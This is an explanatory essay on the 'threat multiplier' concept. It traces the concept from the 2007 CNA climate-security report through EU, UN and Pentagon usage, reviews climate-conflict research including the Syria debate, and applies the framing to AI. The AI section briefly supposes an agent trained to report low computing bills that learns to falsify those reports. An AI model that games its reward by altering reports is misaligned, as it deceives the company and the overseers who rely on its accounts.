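# The "threat multiplier" framing, from climate security to AI

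## What a threat multiplier is

A threat multiplier raises the likelihood or severity of threats that already exist. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, coined the phrase for *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation CNA (2007) on the views of a dozen retired US generals and admirals. In *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”*, Goodman and Baudu explain the phrase as meaning that climate effects interact with "pre-existing threats and other drivers of instability" and can aggravate them. Writers on security have also applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), which they say makes existing attackers, conflicts and hazards worse.

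### A drought and a fraud gang

Somalia's government is fighting al-Shabab, an Islamist insurgency, while rival political factions compete for power. In November 2025, after four failed rainy seasons in a row, the government declared a national drought emergency. In *Climate, Peace and Security Fact Sheet*, Seyuba, Iversen and Duhamel (2026) describe droughts and floods that come too close together for some communities to recover. They write that these shocks interact with the fighting and the political rivalry and deepen an already dire humanitarian crisis.

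The insurgency and the rivalry are the baseline threat, the danger that would exist without the multiplier. The drought is the multiplier, and it works partly through people's livelihoods. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Climate, Peace and Security in Somalia* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes how. Water and usable land run short, and competition for what is left sharpens. Household incomes fall, so more families depend on aid. Fighting then keeps aid from reaching them, which leaves them less able to cope with the next shock. The amplification is the extra insecurity that the multiplier adds to the baseline threat. The drought did not create al-Shabab, and the same summary calls climate change "rarely the main driver of conflict".

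Amplification is harder to observe than the drought or the war, because nobody can see the same Somalia with normal rain. Drought can also raise one threat while lowering another. During the drought of 2020 to 2023, according to an analysis on the news site allAfrica, al-Shabab restricted aid to the areas it controlled and deliberately destroyed water infrastructure, and its conduct caused resentment among the clans. Civilians suffered more at the group's hands, while the group lost goodwill. Anyone who says that drought multiplied "the threat" should therefore specify whether they mean the danger to people living under al-Shabab or the group's strength.

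In a hypothetical AI example, a gang of ten steals money by posing as a bank's fraud department. They write to strangers, wait for replies and talk each victim into a transfer. They write badly in other languages and can keep only so many conversations going at once. Then they start using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write fluently in response to instructions. Their messages now read like a bank's in any language they choose, and the model can keep up hundreds of exchanges at once. The gang, with its intentions and its accounts for moving stolen money, is the baseline threat. The language model is the multiplier, and the amplification is the additional money the gang steals because of it.

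Researchers call the gain in such a case uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with AI than with other tools. (A dual-use task can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, such as growing a virus for vaccine research or for a weapon.) The gang could already have hired a translator or copied letters from other fraudsters, so the uplift is the gain over those options, which may be much smaller than the gain over having no help. A gain at one step may also fail to improve the final result. If the gang runs out of accounts for moving money, better letters only bring in replies that it cannot turn into cash.

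### Force multipliers, risk factors and direct sources of harm

The older military expression "force multiplier" means something different from "threat multiplier." *JP 1-02* (2002), the US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, defines a force multiplier as a capability that significantly increases a combat force's potential when the force adds and uses it, and so improves the odds of a successful mission. BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate* recounts that the Pentagon applied the expression in the 1990s to everything from laser-guided bombs to positioning satellites, and that Goodman's phrase played on it.

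"Force multiplier" describes a tool from its user's point of view, while "threat multiplier" describes something from the point of view of the people in danger. A threat multiplier doesn't need a user; a drought can be one. The gang's language model is a force multiplier for the gang and therefore a threat multiplier for its victims. But a bank that uses a similar model to spot fraudulent messages also has a force multiplier, and that one reduces the threat. So whether AI makes the world more dangerous by making its users more effective depends on who those users are and how much each side gains.

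A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the event that causes it. Hostility between two nuclear powers is a risk factor for nuclear war, while a missile launch would be the event that starts it. Many threat multipliers are also risk factors, but "risk factor" is the broader term because it includes conditions that don't worsen an existing threat. For example, two states racing each other in weapons research may produce a new kind of weapon, which would raise the chance of catastrophe without increasing any earlier threat.

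A direct source of harm, such as a flood that drowns a village, starts a harmful chain of events without a prior threat to act on. The villagers may have been vulnerable, with houses on low ground and no warning system, but a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, not a threat itself. A rough test is to imagine every other threat gone and see what harm remains. The flood would still kill people if there were no bandits in the hills, but a fraud gang's language model would not be used to steal if there were no gang.

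Calling something a multiplier also implies that its effect depends on the conditions it acts on. Four failed rainy seasons in a peaceful country with full granaries would cause hardship but probably not war. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) describes climate stress around Lake Chad, where Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria meet, as acting on economic insecurity, gaps in governance and armed violence all together.

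Hegazi, Remling and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond a “Threat Multiplier”*, object that the phrase "puts the emphasis squarely on climate change" and leaves unexplored the social, economic and political conditions that determine whether climate change affects security at all. Their objection is logically sound. When two causes do damage together, either could be called the multiplier, so one could as well say that bad government multiplies drought. The choice of label mostly reflects what the speaker wants to talk about, but it can also have political effects. Scholars use the word securitisation for presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional or military measures seem justified, and a drought that generals describe in military terms is an obvious candidate.

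### A multiplier can also do harm directly

The Somali drought would have been a disaster even without al-Shabab. In August 2026 about six million people, a third of the population, faced acute hunger, according to World Food Programme figures in allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). Drought, conflict and falling aid budgets all contributed, and no one can attribute each family's hunger to a single cause. But without rain, crops fail and animals die whether or not there is fighting nearby.

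The "threat multiplier" framing has always allowed that climate change also does direct harm. Flooding can make a military base unusable without an enemy attack, and heatwaves kill people in countries at peace. The retired officers on CNA's board recognised this in 2007. Their best-known finding describes climate change as "a threat multiplier for instability in some of the most volatile regions", but the same set of findings lists extreme weather, flooding, rising seas and the spread of deadly diseases, and warns of natural and humanitarian disasters on a far larger scale than today's. A separate chapter covers direct effects on military systems, infrastructure and operations. The board also recommended that the Defense Department assess how rising seas and extreme weather would affect its installations, several of which are on low-lying Pacific islands.

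Similarly, evidence that language models multiply fraud doesn't show whether an AI system could start a harmful chain of events itself. Different systems could play these two roles, or one system could play both in different circumstances.

### AI agents, and three routes to harm

That possibility matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. A simple chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent takes actions itself. If a manager tells an agent to reduce a company's computing bill, it may log in to the company's accounts, write a program that finds idle machines, shut them down and then check the next bill, without anyone approving each step.

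Suppose this agent does damage. The cause may be misuse, in which a person intentionally uses AI to do harm. For example, a thief might gain control of the agent and have it copy the company's customer records. It may be an accident, in which nobody intends the harm and the system fails at its job, as when the agent mistakes the only copy of the records for a duplicate and deletes it. Or it may be misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not want. If training rewarded the agent for reporting low bills, it may have learned to alter the reports, which it does competently although no one asked it to. In practice, accidents and misalignment can be hard to tell apart, since nobody wanted the outcome in either case and an investigator may at first see only the damage.

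The multiplier framing fits misuse best, because the thief already had a motive and a target, and the agent made the theft easier. It fits accidents in part, because a chemical plant could leak before anyone put AI in its control room, and an unreliable AI controller makes a leak more likely. It fits misalignment worst, because nobody was trying to falsify the company's reports until the agent did it.

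The term "threat multiplier" is informative only if whoever uses it names the specific threat that already existed and who or what was behind it. If the existing threat is described broadly enough, every harm counts as an old threat made worse. The first atomic bomb, for example, would count as a mere multiplier of the danger of war. A defender of the framing could argue that the agent only made an old threat worse because companies have always had to worry about false accounts, but that argument relies on a similarly broad description.

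AI also differs here from climate change, for which Goodman came up with the phrase. The 2007 board contrasted climate change with conventional security threats, which involve "a single entity acting in specific ways and points in time". A drought isn't such an entity, but a fraud gang is, and so would be an AI agent that broke into a computer network without anyone ordering it to.

The framing therefore raises two questions that must be answered separately. The first is whether AI amplifies existing threats. Answering it requires comparing what attackers achieve, and how conflicts and hazards develop, with and without AI. The second is whether amplification is the only danger. One well-documented case of serious harm that began with an AI system, with no attacker behind it, would show that it is not.

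## How climate change came to be called a threat multiplier

### From pollution to climate

The phrase came out of the US defence establishment, which had spent the 1990s dealing with its own pollution. Goodman joined the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1987 and worked on nuclear weapons production. During her time there, the country's weapons plants shut because of environmental and safety lapses, and in 1991 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the clean-up would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. From 1993 to 2001 she ran environmental security at the Pentagon. According to BuzzFeed News, about 350 military bases closed during the 1990s, and the Defense Department had to clean up the firing ranges and ammunition dumps left behind.

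At the time, "environmental security" at the Pentagon mostly meant obeying environmental law. Goodman told the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, in 2024 that Fort Bragg had to shut training ranges because it had failed to protect an endangered woodpecker. The army resolved this by treating the bird's habitat as an obstacle that made the training more realistic.

Scholars used the same words for a different subject, the effect of environmental damage on war. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, argued in 1994 that shortages of cropland, water and forests displaced people and weakened governments in poor countries, which contributed to violence, mostly within states. CNA's board made much the same argument in 2007, so the idea is much older than the phrase "threat multiplier".

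The Pentagon first dealt with climate change as a possible limit on its fuel use. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, raised the prospect of caps on fuel for military planes, tanks and ships, and two military officers joined the US delegation. Interest faded after the Senate refused to back the treaty. In 2003 a Pentagon think tank released a scenario of climate catastrophe, which officials quickly played down. That same year, General Charles Wald, deputy commander of US forces in Europe, reviewed the threats facing his command, which then covered 43 African countries. The Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), a summary of the event at which CNA presented its report, describes his finding that long drought in Darfur, in western Sudan, had pushed farmers onto land that herders traditionally used, and that fighting followed. Wald concluded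 that climate change was a serious risk if ignored.

### Eleven officers and four findings

CNA convened its Military Advisory Board in September 2006. Its eleven members were all retired three- and four-star generals and admirals, though CNA's summary rounds the number up to a dozen. Goodman knew them from the Pentagon and recruited them by telephone, asking even the sceptics to look at the evidence. Some doubted that human activity was warming the planet. According to BuzzFeed News, they set that question aside and examined climate change as they would a nuclear weapon or a political crisis.

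Their report, published in April 2007, made four findings:

- Climate change seriously threatens US national security.
- It is a threat multiplier for instability in some of the world's most volatile regions.
- It will raise tensions in stable regions too. The board expected pressure on Europe and the United States to take in refugees, and more disaster work for armed forces that were already stretched.
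- It is bound up with national security and dependence on foreign oil, so that a remedy for one affects the others.

The second finding rests on a four-step argument linking weather to terrorism. First, food production falls, disease spreads, clean water runs short and large numbers of people move. Second, governments that were barely coping fail to meet the demands on them. Third, internal conflict, extremism and authoritarian rule become more likely. Fourth, the United States gets drawn in, either to steady a country before extremists exploit the disorder or to help rebuild it after a war. General Lawrence Farrell, a board member, explained the link to terrorism at the Wilson Center event, saying that terrorists "go to weak places where governance is weak and society is weak."

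Scientists can measure and project much of the first step, because it concerns crops, rivers and disease. The later steps depend on politics, including how well a government responds, whom it favours and whether anyone organises people with grievances. Researchers still dispute how often these steps follow. If each step followed from the one before it half the time, climate stress would bring in American forces one time in sixteen. That makes the sequence unlikely in any one country, but the board was worried about many countries at once. CNA says climate change would produce several chronic conditions around the world within the same period. With dozens of fragile states under strain, and a one-in-sixteen chance in each, American forces would still probably be drawn into more than one.

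### Goodman's phrase

By early 2007 the board had a draft and needed a short way to express its conclusion. Goodman told the Wilson Center that she wanted a term that would work with defence readers and reach a wider public. She told BuzzFeed News that she "just put out there one day" the idea of talking about it this way. *“Threat multiplier?!” Now we're talking!*, from the Austrian radio station FM4, places her at a table with military commanders when she first used the term.

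These accounts agree, but they all come from Goodman. Her interviewers gave the explanation that she was playing on "force multiplier". The Wilson Center's host offered it while also asking whether the meeting took place in 2007, and Goodman answered "That's right."

Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, also credits the 2007 report with introducing the phrase. Someone may have used it earlier in passing, since "force multiplier" was already a cliché and only one word had to change. But the official documents that made "threat multiplier" standard all came after April 2007.

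The military term "force multiplier" was already vague. A writer on the blog The Navalist complains that people use it for anything that makes success more likely, so it means only that the original chance is multiplied by "some unspecified number greater than one". Goodman's phrase leaves the number unspecified too. Taken literally, though, it would mean that if B is the baseline threat and m is the multiplier, the total threat is m × B and the amplification is (m − 1) × B. Where B is zero, even a severe drought would add no threat.

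The board used the term "threat multiplier" more loosely. Its members expected climate change to add to tensions in stable regions, and adding, unlike multiplying, produces a danger even where there was none before. They also called climate change itself a threat to the United States. Later writers mostly quoted the second of the four findings, the only one that contains the phrase.

### Why it suited defence readers

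The phrase was easy for its intended audience to accept because it described climate change as making the threats they already faced harder to deal with, rather than as a new threat. In her Wilson Center interview, Goodman listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, nuclear weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks among those threats. An official who had spent a career on any of them could take up climate change without giving up the old subject or its budget.

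People could also call climate change a threat multiplier without believing that it starts wars by itself. Busby calls the phrase a shorthand that avoids the charge of environmental determinism, the view that physical conditions alone decide what happens to a society. Critics can answer the claim that drought caused the war in Darfur by pointing out that other dry places stayed at peace, and that Sudan's government armed the militias who did much of the killing. Neither point refutes the claim that drought made a bad situation worse. The weakness of that claim is that almost nothing could refute it, since it would be true even if drought's effect were tiny.

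Military planners were also used to preparing for things that might not happen. At the Wilson Center event, General Paul Kern, another board member, said that officers plan for the extremes, from the worst case to the best. David Thomas of the British Embassy saw an advantage in bringing in people who think like this because governments regard security as "an imperative, not an option", though critics of securitisation object to this urgency.

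The report led the Senate Armed Services Committee, at the request of Senators John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, to ask the Defense Department to assess climate risks and include them in its strategy. Marc Levy, a political scientist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News that the generals "took the wind out of the sails of a lot of climate denialists." The generals had less effect on party politics. According to the same article, American climate politics became intensely partisan over the decade after the report, and in 2014 CNA's board was "dismayed" by how polarised the subject had become.

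### Brussels and the United Nations

European officials adopted the phrase within a year. *Climate change and international security* (2008), a joint paper by the European Commission and Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, says that climate change is "best viewed as a threat multiplier" that worsens existing trends, tensions and instability. It describes the core challenge as the overburdening of states that are already fragile and prone to conflict.

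The American officers had worried about failed states and terrorists, while Solana and the Commission worried about migration towards Europe, the security of its energy supplies and the strain on international institutions. The phrase "threat multiplier" does not specify which threats, so each government could apply it to the threats it already had.

Solana and the Commission listed seven threats, and the phrase "threat multiplier" suits only some of them. It suits conflict over resources, because they expected shortages of land, water and fish to worsen existing disputes, especially where access to those resources was already a political matter. It also suits radicalisation in weak states, migration and tension over energy. It fits poorly with damage to coastal cities and ports, or with the loss of territory, since a rising sea can submerge a small island state that isn't involved in any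 dispute.

The last item on their list, pressure on international governance, is harder to classify as an existing threat that climate change multiplies. They predicted resentment between the countries most responsible for climate change and those that suffer most from it, and further tension over policies to limit it. Old grievances between rich and poor countries would contribute to such a dispute, but the dispute would be about climate change itself, so it could not have existed beforehand.

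They also made stronger causal claims than the phrase "threat multiplier" suggests. They introduced the seven threats as forms of conflict "driven by climate change", and stated that climate change was already having a major impact on the war in Darfur. Official documents often open with the cautious phrase and make stronger claims later.

The United Nations came to the phrase more slowly. The Security Council held its first debate on climate change in April 2007, the month of CNA's report, with Britain in the chair, and developing countries questioned whether the subject was any of the Council's business. In June 2009 the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, for a report on the possible security implications. The European Union sent in a submission that repeated its sentence of 2008 almost word for word. Ban's report, published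 that September as document A/64/350, also presented climate change as a threat multiplier, and it separated five channels from climate change to insecurity:

- Vulnerability: climate change threatens food supplies and health and exposes more people to extreme weather.
- Development: slower growth leaves states less able to keep order.
- Coping: people respond to hardship by migrating or by competing for resources, and either can lead to conflict.
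- Statelessness: a country may lose its territory, and its citizens their state.
- International conflict: states may fall out over shared rivers or over resources with no agreed border.

This list is more useful than CNA's single chain because a reader can accept one channel and doubt another. For example, evidence that drought rarely causes fighting between states would weaken the last channel but not the first. The list also includes statelessness, which climate change could cause without multiplying an existing threat.

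Ban's report also introduced a companion term, "threat minimizers", for conditions or actions that are desirable in their own right and also lower the risk of insecurity from climate change. They include cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer climate, economic development, democratic government, strong institutions, international cooperation and mediation. If climate change multiplies existing problems, a government can reduce the harm by limiting either the multiplier or the problems. For example, if a country settles its disputes over grazing land, there are fewer conflicts for a drought to worsen. "Threat minimizer" never became nearly as popular as "threat multiplier", perhaps because it describes things that governments had already promised to do for other reasons.

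In July 2011 the Security Council returned to the subject. The United Nations press release *Security Council, in Statement, Says “Contextual Information”* contains two different claims about cause. The Council's fifteen members agreed to say only that a changing climate might eventually make "certain existing threats" worse. Ban told them that climate change not only worsens threats to peace and security but is itself such a threat. Small island states had the strongest reason to prefer Ban's claim.

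### Accelerant and catalyst

The Pentagon initially called climate change an "accelerant" rather than a multiplier. At the time, Congress required the Defense Department to publish a Quadrennial Defense Review, a statement of strategy, every four years. The 2010 review was the first to address climate change. It acknowledged that climate change alone does not cause conflict, but called it a possible "accelerant of instability or conflict". An accelerant makes a fire spread faster, so the word implies that other factors cause a conflict and climate change speeds it up. "Accelerant" therefore describes timing and speed, while "multiplier" describes how likely or how severe a conflict will be. Few people kept this distinction. The 2007 Wilson Center summary had already combined the two ideas, describing climate impacts that have "multiplier effects, accelerating traditional security threats".

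By 2014 the Pentagon had adopted Goodman's phrase. That year's review describes the effects of climate change as "threat multipliers that will aggravate stressors abroad". It lists the stressors as poverty, environmental degradation, political instability and social tensions, and says these conditions "can enable terrorist activity and other forms of violence". In this version, climate change worsens hardship, which may or may not lead to violence. This is a weaker claim about war than a hurried reader would take from the mention of terrorism.

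Two months later, however, sixteen retired officers on the CNA Military Advisory Board endorsed the board's 2007 findings in *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change* (2014). They judged that many of the risks were advancing noticeably faster than the first board had expected. In many areas, they wrote, the projected impacts would be "more than threat multipliers" and would serve as catalysts for instability and conflict. The Energy Foundation, a US grant-maker that supports clean energy, sponsored the report.

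In chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction, much as an accelerant does. In everyday English, a catalyst sets events going, and the board must have meant this, since it offered the word as something more than a multiplier. The change matters most when someone asks about a particular war. If a drought was an accelerant, the war would still have come without it, but later or more slowly, whereas if the drought was a catalyst, the war would not have begun when it did, and perhaps not at all. "Multiplier" is compatible with either answer, because a drought that raises the likelihood of war across fifty countries must lead some of them into wars they would otherwise have avoided, but nobody can say which ones.

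A claim about a catalyst therefore needs more evidence than a claim about a multiplier. The board pointed to drought, flooding, food shortages and mass migration that were already straining governments in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. It also appealed to military judgement. "Speaking as a soldier, we never have 100 percent certainty," General Gordon Sullivan said, adding that anyone who waits for it will come to harm on the battlefield. His argument is a good reason to prepare for a war that drought might set off, but it isn't evidence that drought has already set one off.

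The board's members did not settle on how widely the stronger word, "catalyst", applied. They wrote in their report that climate impacts were already acting as catalysts for conflict in vulnerable areas, and expected the same in "many areas" in future. In *National Security and Climate Change*, her slides for a talk that June, Goodman (2014) limited the observed effect to "some areas". The officers also thought the same pressures should have been a catalyst for cooperation between states, and regretted that they were not. Goodman kept using the older phrase. In 2024 she published a book, *Threat Multiplier*, and in an interview about it with the Wilson Center she called prolonged drought a catalyst for conflict in fragile regions and, moments later, called climate instability the threat multiplier for everything else.

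### The phrase since 2022

NATO called climate change "a crisis and threat multiplier" in its 2022 Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the alliance's purpose and tasks. Researchers writing about Somalia and Lake Chad in 2026 still described climate stress in much the same terms. Some specialists had tired of the phrase well before then. Busby argued in 2020 that it had been useful in 2007 because it got people to recognise that climate change and security were linked at all, but that research had since moved on.

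The US government changed course for reasons unrelated to such scholarly doubts. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". The same month the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their Annual Threat Assessment, a report to Congress on the main dangers to the country, after including it for more than a decade. At a Senate hearing Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, asked Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, why it was missing. She replied that the assessment focused on the most extreme and critical direct threats. The short declaration that NATO's leaders issued at their summit in The Hague that June was mostly about military spending and did not mention climate change either.

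Gabbard's word "direct" shows a weakness in the phrase. Goodman had brought climate change into defence planning as something that makes other threats worse, so officials who want a list of direct threats can leave it out without disputing anything the board wrote. The physical hazards are harder to exclude on that ground. When Goodman explained to the Wilson Center why the armed forces could not ignore the climate, one of her examples was a typhoon that had badly damaged Guam, where the United States has major bases.

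## What conflict studies show about climate as a multiplier

### What the claim predicts

If climate change is a threat multiplier, drought and heat should raise the risk of war most where that risk is already high, which is an interaction effect. If drought raised the risk by the same amount everywhere, it would still be a cause of war, but its effect would be additive.

The table gives invented figures for the chance that a new armed conflict breaks out in a given year.

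| Effect of drought | Stable country, normal year | Stable country, drought | Fragile country, normal year | Fragile country, drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two points everywhere | 1% | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Multiplies the risk by 1.5 everywhere | 1% | 1.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Matters only in fragile countries | 1% | 1% | 10% | 15% |

The first row shows no interaction. In the second, drought adds half a percentage point in the stable country and five points in the fragile one, as the formula m × B implies when m is 1.5. But a researcher who measured percentage increases would find no interaction in that row either, since the risk rises by 50% in both countries. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same data show an interaction.

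The second and third rows are hard to tell apart because stable countries have so few wars. Suppose researchers have records of a thousand drought years in stable countries. The second row predicts 15 new conflicts in those years and the third predicts 10. But if the third row were correct, chance alone would still produce 15 or more about one time in twelve. The first row is easier to rule out because it predicts 30.

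### Comparing each place with itself

Researchers can't impose droughts on half the world's countries and watch what happens. Nor can they learn much from comparing hot countries with cold ones, since Nigeria and Norway differ in far more than climate. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, therefore relied on studies that compare each place with itself in different years. They collected 60 of these, covering everything from drivers honking their horns in hot weather to the fall of empires, and reanalysed some whose original methods fell short. Most of the studies use a version of this model:

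conflict in place i at time t = β × climate + μᵢ + θₜ + error

The term μᵢ absorbs lasting differences between places, such as their history and institutions, and θₜ absorbs changes over time that affect all the places, such as economic growth. β then measures the effect of unusual weather. Hsiang and colleagues also excluded results that held income constant. Heat can lower incomes, and if heat leads to violence through poverty, comparing only people on equal incomes would hide the effect.

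"Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict" (2013) measured climate in standard deviations, or how far a place's weather usually strays from its own average. For each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, the median estimates were a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in conflict between groups. Averages that gave more weight to the more precise studies were lower, at 2.3% and 11.1%. All 27 estimates of the effect of warmth since 1950 pointed towards more conflict.

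These results support the claim that climate affects conflict, but they don't directly test whether it multiplies other threats. The model has a single β, so within each study a given change in climate adds the same amount of conflict everywhere, as in the first row of the table. Dividing that amount by the average level of conflict gives a percentage, which can look like a multiplier but isn't evidence of one. A direct test needs another term, γ × climate × fragility, and if climate multiplies other threats, γ should be above zero. Hsiang and colleagues did find hints of this. Poorer populations seemed to respond more strongly, and civil war in rich countries, where it is rare, did not depend much on climate. The true effects also seemed to differ a good deal between settings.

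Twenty-six researchers, Busby among them, disputed the analysis. Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all*, made three objections:

- The studies overlapped. Of 22 on modern group conflict, 19 included African countries, so the analysis partly counted the same wars again and again and overstated its own precision.
- The studies measured different things, from non-violent land seizures to civil wars. Averaging them, they wrote, was a bit like averaging the prices of apples and oranges.
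- The sample was unrepresentative. It left out later studies that had revisited the same questions and reached other answers, and it took only one climate measure from each study, in many cases the one with the strongest effect.

Buhaug and colleagues then redid the calculation for civil conflict alone, using all the main climate measures and the weather of the previous period. The median effect fell to 3.5% per standard deviation, and the range included large effects in both directions.

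In *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that this range showed how much results differed between studies, not how uncertain the average was. They gave the example of a hundred people with ages spread evenly from 1 to 100, a sample that puts the average age at about 50, with a range of uncertainty from only 45 to 56. They also found that a programming error, a mismatch between capital and small letters, had dropped one study's large temperature effect. With these and other corrections, the estimate was 3.9% and clearly above zero for the previous year's weather, 10% for the same year's weather, and 4.1% for both years together.

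Hsiang and colleagues were right about the statistics of the average. They also showed that the average effect would become indistinguishable from zero only if they had missed more than 80 studies, all with results as negative as the most negative one they had. But the objection that the studies are too different to combine still holds, because even a precise average may not describe any of them. The spread of results also matters more than the average for the multiplier claim. If drought leads to war in some countries and does nothing in others, results should vary widely, and an average across all of them would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

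### The conditions that matter

A more direct test is to sort countries by some condition and compare how much harm climate shocks do in each group. Schleussner, Donges and colleagues (2016) did this for ethnic division, using global data, in *Armed-conflict risks enhanced by climate-related disasters in ethnically fractionalized countries*. They found that climate-related disasters raised the risk of armed conflict breaking out in ethnically divided countries, but found no sign that disasters trigger wars directly. Their explanation is that when a disaster raises tensions, people can split along existing ethnic lines.

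According to PreventionWeb's *Climate disasters increase risks of armed conflicts*, Tobias Ide of the University of Melbourne and his colleagues found a link between disasters and conflict only in countries that had large populations, shut some ethnic groups out of politics and were relatively poor. This finding is closer to the third row of the table.

Such findings call for some caution because researchers can test many conditions. A researcher who tests twenty irrelevant ones at the usual 5% threshold has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to matter. Two teams found that ethnic politics mattered, which makes that result somewhat more credible, although a country can have many ethnic groups without excluding any of them from power.

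*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that has since identified more conditions. Drought is more likely to lead to violence where people depend on farming, where they lack wells and irrigation, where the state discriminates against an ethnic group, and where people already have grievances that the government fails to address. Drought affects riots and fighting between communities more than full civil wars. Xie and colleagues conclude that climate change amplifies the risk of conflict in places already prone to violence, but is usually not the most important cause. They add that several older studies found no general link, while many newer ones that used finer-grained data and considered local conditions have found a link.

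Climate shocks can also reduce violence. Armed groups tend to fight less for a while after a disaster hurts them. Good rain can increase violence because it feeds rebels who live off the land, gives cattle raiders thick vegetation to hide in, and washes away their tracks. In these cases, m in the formula would be below one for drought and above one for rain. So even the direction of the effect depends on who is fighting and how they support themselves.

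Researchers' choice of places affects what they can learn. *Sampling bias in climate-conflict research* (Adams, Ide, Barnett and Detges, 2018) argued that the field concentrates on places already at war. Marc Levy, the Columbia political scientist who had credited the generals with weakening climate denial, replied the same year that this bias does not lead to exaggerated claims. Each side has a point. A study that compares a violent district with itself in wet and dry years can measure the effect there correctly, however the district was chosen. But such a study covers only fragile places, the right-hand half of the table. It may find that drought adds five points to the risk there, but it cannot show whether drought adds as much in stable places. It also leaves out communities that shared scarce water peacefully, which may offer the best evidence about what keeps drought from leading to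 violence.

### Eleven experts

By 2019, researchers on both sides had spent years accusing each other of using bad methods. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how much these researchers agreed. The team recruited 11 leading scholars from about 65 candidates, choosing them for the variety of their disciplines and previous conclusions. According to panel members writing in New Security Beat, the 11 included Burke and Buhaug, who had been among the most vocal opponents. The team interviewed each expert for six to eight hours, using questions designed to counter overconfidence, such as how the expert might be wrong. The group then met for two days, and the experts could revise their answers afterward.

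All 11 agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the previous century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ranged from 3% to 20%. On average, they judged that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of past conflicts. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13% with 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and 26% with 4°C. At 4°C, individual answers ranged from 10% to 50%. These forecasts assume that societies' wealth and governance stay as they are today, so they isolate the effect of warming and don't predict how many wars there will be.

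The experts also ranked causes of conflict from a list of 16. They judged four to be especially influential: low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent conflict. They ranked climate low and were more uncertain about its influence than about that of any other cause.

Climate can rank low among the causes of conflict and still be a multiplier. In the last row of the table, a fragile country in drought has a 15% risk. Without the drought, the risk would be 10%, so the drought accounts for five points. Without the fragility, it would be 1%, so fragility accounts for 14. These add up to 19 points rather than 15 because five of the points need both causes and are counted twice. (One of the 15 points belongs to neither cause, since a stable country in a normal year already has a 1% risk.) When causes interact, their shares of the risk don't add up to 100%, so an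 estimate that climate influenced 10% doesn't mean that everything else accounts for 90%. The ranking is more useful for deciding what to do, since in this example ending the fragility would prevent far more wars than ending the drought. The experts thought it more likely than not that large investments in tackling the known causes of conflict would also reduce climate-related risk.

Their estimates are informed opinions about existing studies, several of which they had written themselves, so they don't count as new evidence. Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, also criticizes the study for blurring the difference between "climate" and "climate change". Mach and colleagues included ordinary variation in the weather, such as droughts that would have happened without human emissions. Their range of 3% to 20% therefore can't be taken as the share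 of conflict risk that global warming has influenced.

### Syria, link by link

Syria became the best-known example of climate change as a threat multiplier. Its civil war grew out of protests in 2011, a few years after a severe drought. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, argued that human influence on the climate had made a three-year drought as severe as this one two to three times more likely. They wrote that the drought caused widespread crop failure, drove farming families into the cities, and had "a catalytic effect" on political unrest. US President Barack Obama said that drought related to climate change had "helped fuel the early unrest".

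Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, challenged each link in this chain.

They agreed that the drought was real. In the winter of 2007–08, the north-eastern city of Deir ez-Zor got 12% of its normal rain. But the rest of the country mostly escaped it. Over the three drought years, Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than average, and Dara'a, the town where by most accounts the war began, had close to its usual amount. By the winter of 2009–10, rainfall in the north-east was near normal or better.

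Selby and colleagues also doubted that human emissions were to blame for the drought. Kelley and colleagues had relied on a long-term drying trend across the Fertile Crescent, which includes parts of 14 other countries. Selby and colleagues found that only 20% of the weather-station records showed a significant decline, and that most of the apparent trend came from one dry decade, 1999 to 2008. They also argued that even if warming makes such droughts more likely, it need not have caused this one. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a claim about risk. If human influence made these droughts two to three times more likely, between half and two-thirds of them would not have happened without it. Their doubts about the trend are more damaging, because without the trend there is no reason to accept the "two to three times" estimate.

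The next link was migration, and Kelley and colleagues wrote that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people. Selby and colleagues traced this number to a short news report quoting a single Syrian official, and suspected that it referred to people affected by the drought, not displaced by it. The United Nations and the Syrian government used an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 families, and many people had been leaving the north-east before the drought began. The government had also removed fuel subsidies in May 2008, which raised fuel prices by 342% overnight, and fertiliser subsidies a year later. Since farmers in the worst-hit province irrigated most of their wheat, Selby and colleagues concluded that losing the subsidies must have hurt them more than the lack of rain.

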